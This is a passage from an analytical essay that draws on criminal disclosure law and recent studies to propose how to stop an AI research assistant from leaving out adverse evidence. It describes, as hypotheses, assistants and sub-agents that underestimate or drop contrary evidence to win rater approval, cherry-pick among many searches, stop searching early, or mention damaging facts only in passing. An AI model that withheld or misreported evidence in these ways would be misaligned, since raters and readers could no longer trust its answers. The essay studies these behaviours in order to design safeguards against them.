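| Show the adverse items if together they would change the verdict, with accurate estimates | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 43% | Rejects |
| The same rule, but the assistant's estimates are too low | None | 95% | Approves |
| Show everything adverse | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 43% | Rejects |
| Show everything adverse, but the assistant overlooks the appendix | 6, 8, 9 | 60% | Approves |

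In the third row, the assistant estimates that item 6 halves the odds and that each of the others divides them by 1.5. It predicts that the rater would still be 73% sure after seeing all four, so the rule lets it withhold them all. The materiality test has long had this weakness, and training on approval could make it worse, because the assistant would earn more approval by underestimating the items' effect than by estimating it accurately.

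The narrower rule would be unsafe even with accurate estimates. If items 6 and 7 did not exist, a rater who saw everything would approve the answer with 82% confidence. Items 8 and 9 would not change her decision, so the rule would let the assistant withhold them and leave her 95% confident. Her higher confidence matters if training rewards confidence as well as approval, or if a reader later relies on the answer.

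The broader rule avoids both problems, but the last row shows that it still depends on recognising adverse evidence. An assistant that has already drafted an answer is probably poorly placed to do that. A separate model could go through the pool without seeing the draft and mark what bears on each side, much as the new prosecutors in the Stevens case read the old files with no stake in the conviction. Fox and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since their method also separates listing the facts from writing the note, but nobody has tested it on an assistant's choice of sources.

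### What the sub-agents found

An assistant can divide a large research task among sub-agents (other models or copies of itself), which read documents and send back summaries. A sub-agent may read a study that contradicts the draft answer and leave it out of its summary. The study then never reaches the assistant writing the answer, so the assistant can't disclose it.

*Kyles* dealt with a similar problem by treating what the police know as known to the prosecutor. The equivalent rule would treat anything a sub-agent opened as known to the assistant. This rule should be easier to follow than *Kyles*, because the developer runs the sub-agents and can keep everything they read. Some prosecutors, by contrast, may not look at police personnel files. If the duty covered only what reached the main assistant, training could favour summaries that leave out bad news. Daughety and Reinganum's model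 predicts a similar effect when prosecutors separate the handling of exculpatory evidence from the rest of the work.

Documents that nobody opened are harder to deal with. Garoupa and Rizzolli warned that a duty to disclose might discourage prosecutors from investigating, and an assistant that must show whatever it finds could likewise learn to stop searching early. A developer can require a fixed number of searches for contrary evidence on every question and have a separate model run them. This would take more computing time, but the assistant would gain less by not looking.

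### Full access and floods of material

Giving the rater the whole pool would remove the need to trust the assistant's selection, but few raters would read it all. At three minutes a document, a pool of 300 would take 15 hours to read. Some Texas defence lawyers never opened the electronic evidence they had received, even though they had a client to defend. Jain and colleagues found that raters who received search results without selected quotations did no better than raters with no help.

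The quotations were useful because someone had selected them, so a sensible duty would keep the selection and add to it. The rater could see the assistant's best evidence, followed by a short list of all the adverse evidence with a link to each passage, while auditors could see the full pool of evidence. Twenty articles repeating one press release should count as a single item, or an assistant could bury an unfavorable study among duplicates. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly proposes that research agents link every key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions instead of hiding them.

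### Searches that auditors can rerun

A developer can record an assistant's queries, the results and the documents it opened, then run the search again with the results in a different order, whereas nobody can repeat a police investigation to see what a different detective would have written down. *From Fluent to Verifiable* warns that people often cannot audit an agent's selection of evidence afterwards, so developers need to start keeping these records before anyone suspects a problem. They should also save copies of web pages, which may change or disappear.

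The nearest thing to a direct test of completeness is by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. They gave each document in a fixed pool a score from −1 to 1, according to which side it supported and how strongly. For a pool of N documents with scores Y₁ to Y_N, the conclusion that the whole pool supports is the average:

(Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

An agent that opens only some of the documents may get a very different average. The researchers' method predicts a score for every document in the pool, then corrects the total using the prediction errors on the documents the agent opened. Documents the agent was unlikely to choose get more weight, much as a pollster gives extra weight to groups that rarely answer surveys. The method requires a log of how likely the agent was to choose each document and to keep searching.

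Xiao and colleagues tried this on a public research agent with 36 debated questions, putting either the supporting or the opposing documents first. After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read was off by 0.57, and reversing the order changed it by 0.58. The corrected estimate was off by 0.23, and reversing the order changed it by 0.07. In a separate test on medical reviews, the correction reduced the error by only 9%.

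The log adds less to the method's accuracy than these figures suggest. Predicting the scores of the whole pool while ignoring what the agent read gave an error of 0.24, almost as low as the full method's. An auditor with access to the pool can apparently learn most of what she needs by reading it. The method also needs a fixed pool, which the open web does not provide, and the researchers did not test whether the method helped raters or changed how an assistant chose its evidence.

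Audits of random answers, like the English inspections of ordinary case files, would cover omissions that no rater had complained about. They would be much cheaper than having lawyers read files, because a model could do the first reading. But an auditor with a complete log of one search may still be unable to tell that the assistant ran many searches and chose that one.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with models that predict things like whether a borrower will repay a loan. For each of four datasets, they trained more than 2,000 models and kept those whose error was within 1% of that of a model chosen in good faith. At least one of these models would reverse the decision for 5% of people in the income data, 13% and 49% in two sets of credit data, and 38% in data on whether defendants would be rearrested.

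A company could pick whichever model gave the result it wanted and hand an auditor that model's code and training data. The auditor would reproduce the result but learn nothing about the models the company had discarded. Chou and colleagues concluded that an auditor could catch this only if the company had registered in advance how it would choose a model. Among the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards they reviewed, they found no setting that required such registration.

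An assistant, or its developer, could similarly run 50 searches and submit the one that looked most convincing. Auditors would therefore need the logs of all 50 and a search limit that the developer had set beforehand. This is an inference from Chou and colleagues' work, which did not involve research assistants.

### Penalties for every omission caught

Prosecutors seldom face discipline even after a court finds a violation, but a developer training an AI assistant can penalize every omission a checker detects, without proving intent or persuading a disciplinary committee. As in the economic models, the expected penalty must still at least equal the gain from leaving evidence out. If a checker catches 37% of omissions, as Fox and colleagues' better version did, and is run on every answer, the penalty has to be about 2.7 times the gain. If it is run on one answer in 20, the penalty has to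 be about 54 times the gain.

Reading every answer is the better choice, but false alarms are then a serious problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers leave out adverse evidence. At Fox and colleagues' rates, the checker would flag 37 of those and 56 of the 900 complete answers, so 60% of the penalties would fall on complete answers. The more cautious version would flag about 25 incomplete answers and 24 complete ones. These rates come from medical notes and could be better or worse for research answers.

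An assistant trained under such penalties might learn to list everything remotely adverse, which would bring back the flood of material. It might also learn to mention a damaging fact only once, in passing, which is the case where both versions of Fox and colleagues' checker failed. A developer could reduce the false alarms by having a person or a stronger model confirm each flag before it counted. The developer could also test for passing mentions by planting known adverse items in the pool.

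Another approach is to train assistants to report their own omissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in a quarter of the training GPT-5 performed a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. A developer could similarly ask an assistant to report adverse evidence it left out of an answer. However, withholding a source is a different problem from breaking an instruction, and an assistant cannot report a document whose significance it has missed.

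### An opponent with access to the pool

A defendant at least has a lawyer whose job is to look for what the prosecution left out, but a rater has no equivalent unless the developer adds one, for example by having a second model argue against the assistant's answer.

The evidence on whether showing raters opposing AI arguments helps them is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one AI model argue opposite sides of questions about science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Human judges chose the right answer 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. When a single model argued for one side, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Weaker AI models did not reliably benefit as judges. One improved from 85% to 90%, while another fell from 85% to 79%, though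 the fall could be chance. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two opposing AI cases and found no improvement. Those raters did worse than raters who saw only search results and quotations.

The opponent's access to evidence may explain part of the difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from revealing hidden evidence rather than from the arguing.

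If that is right, an opposing model should be able to search the whole evidence pool, including everything the sub-agents read. A model that sees only the assistant's quotations is in the position of Brady's trial lawyer, who had several of Boblit's statements but not the one in which Boblit admitted the killing. The opposing model should probably also be a different model from the assistant, because a copy is likely to overlook the same things.
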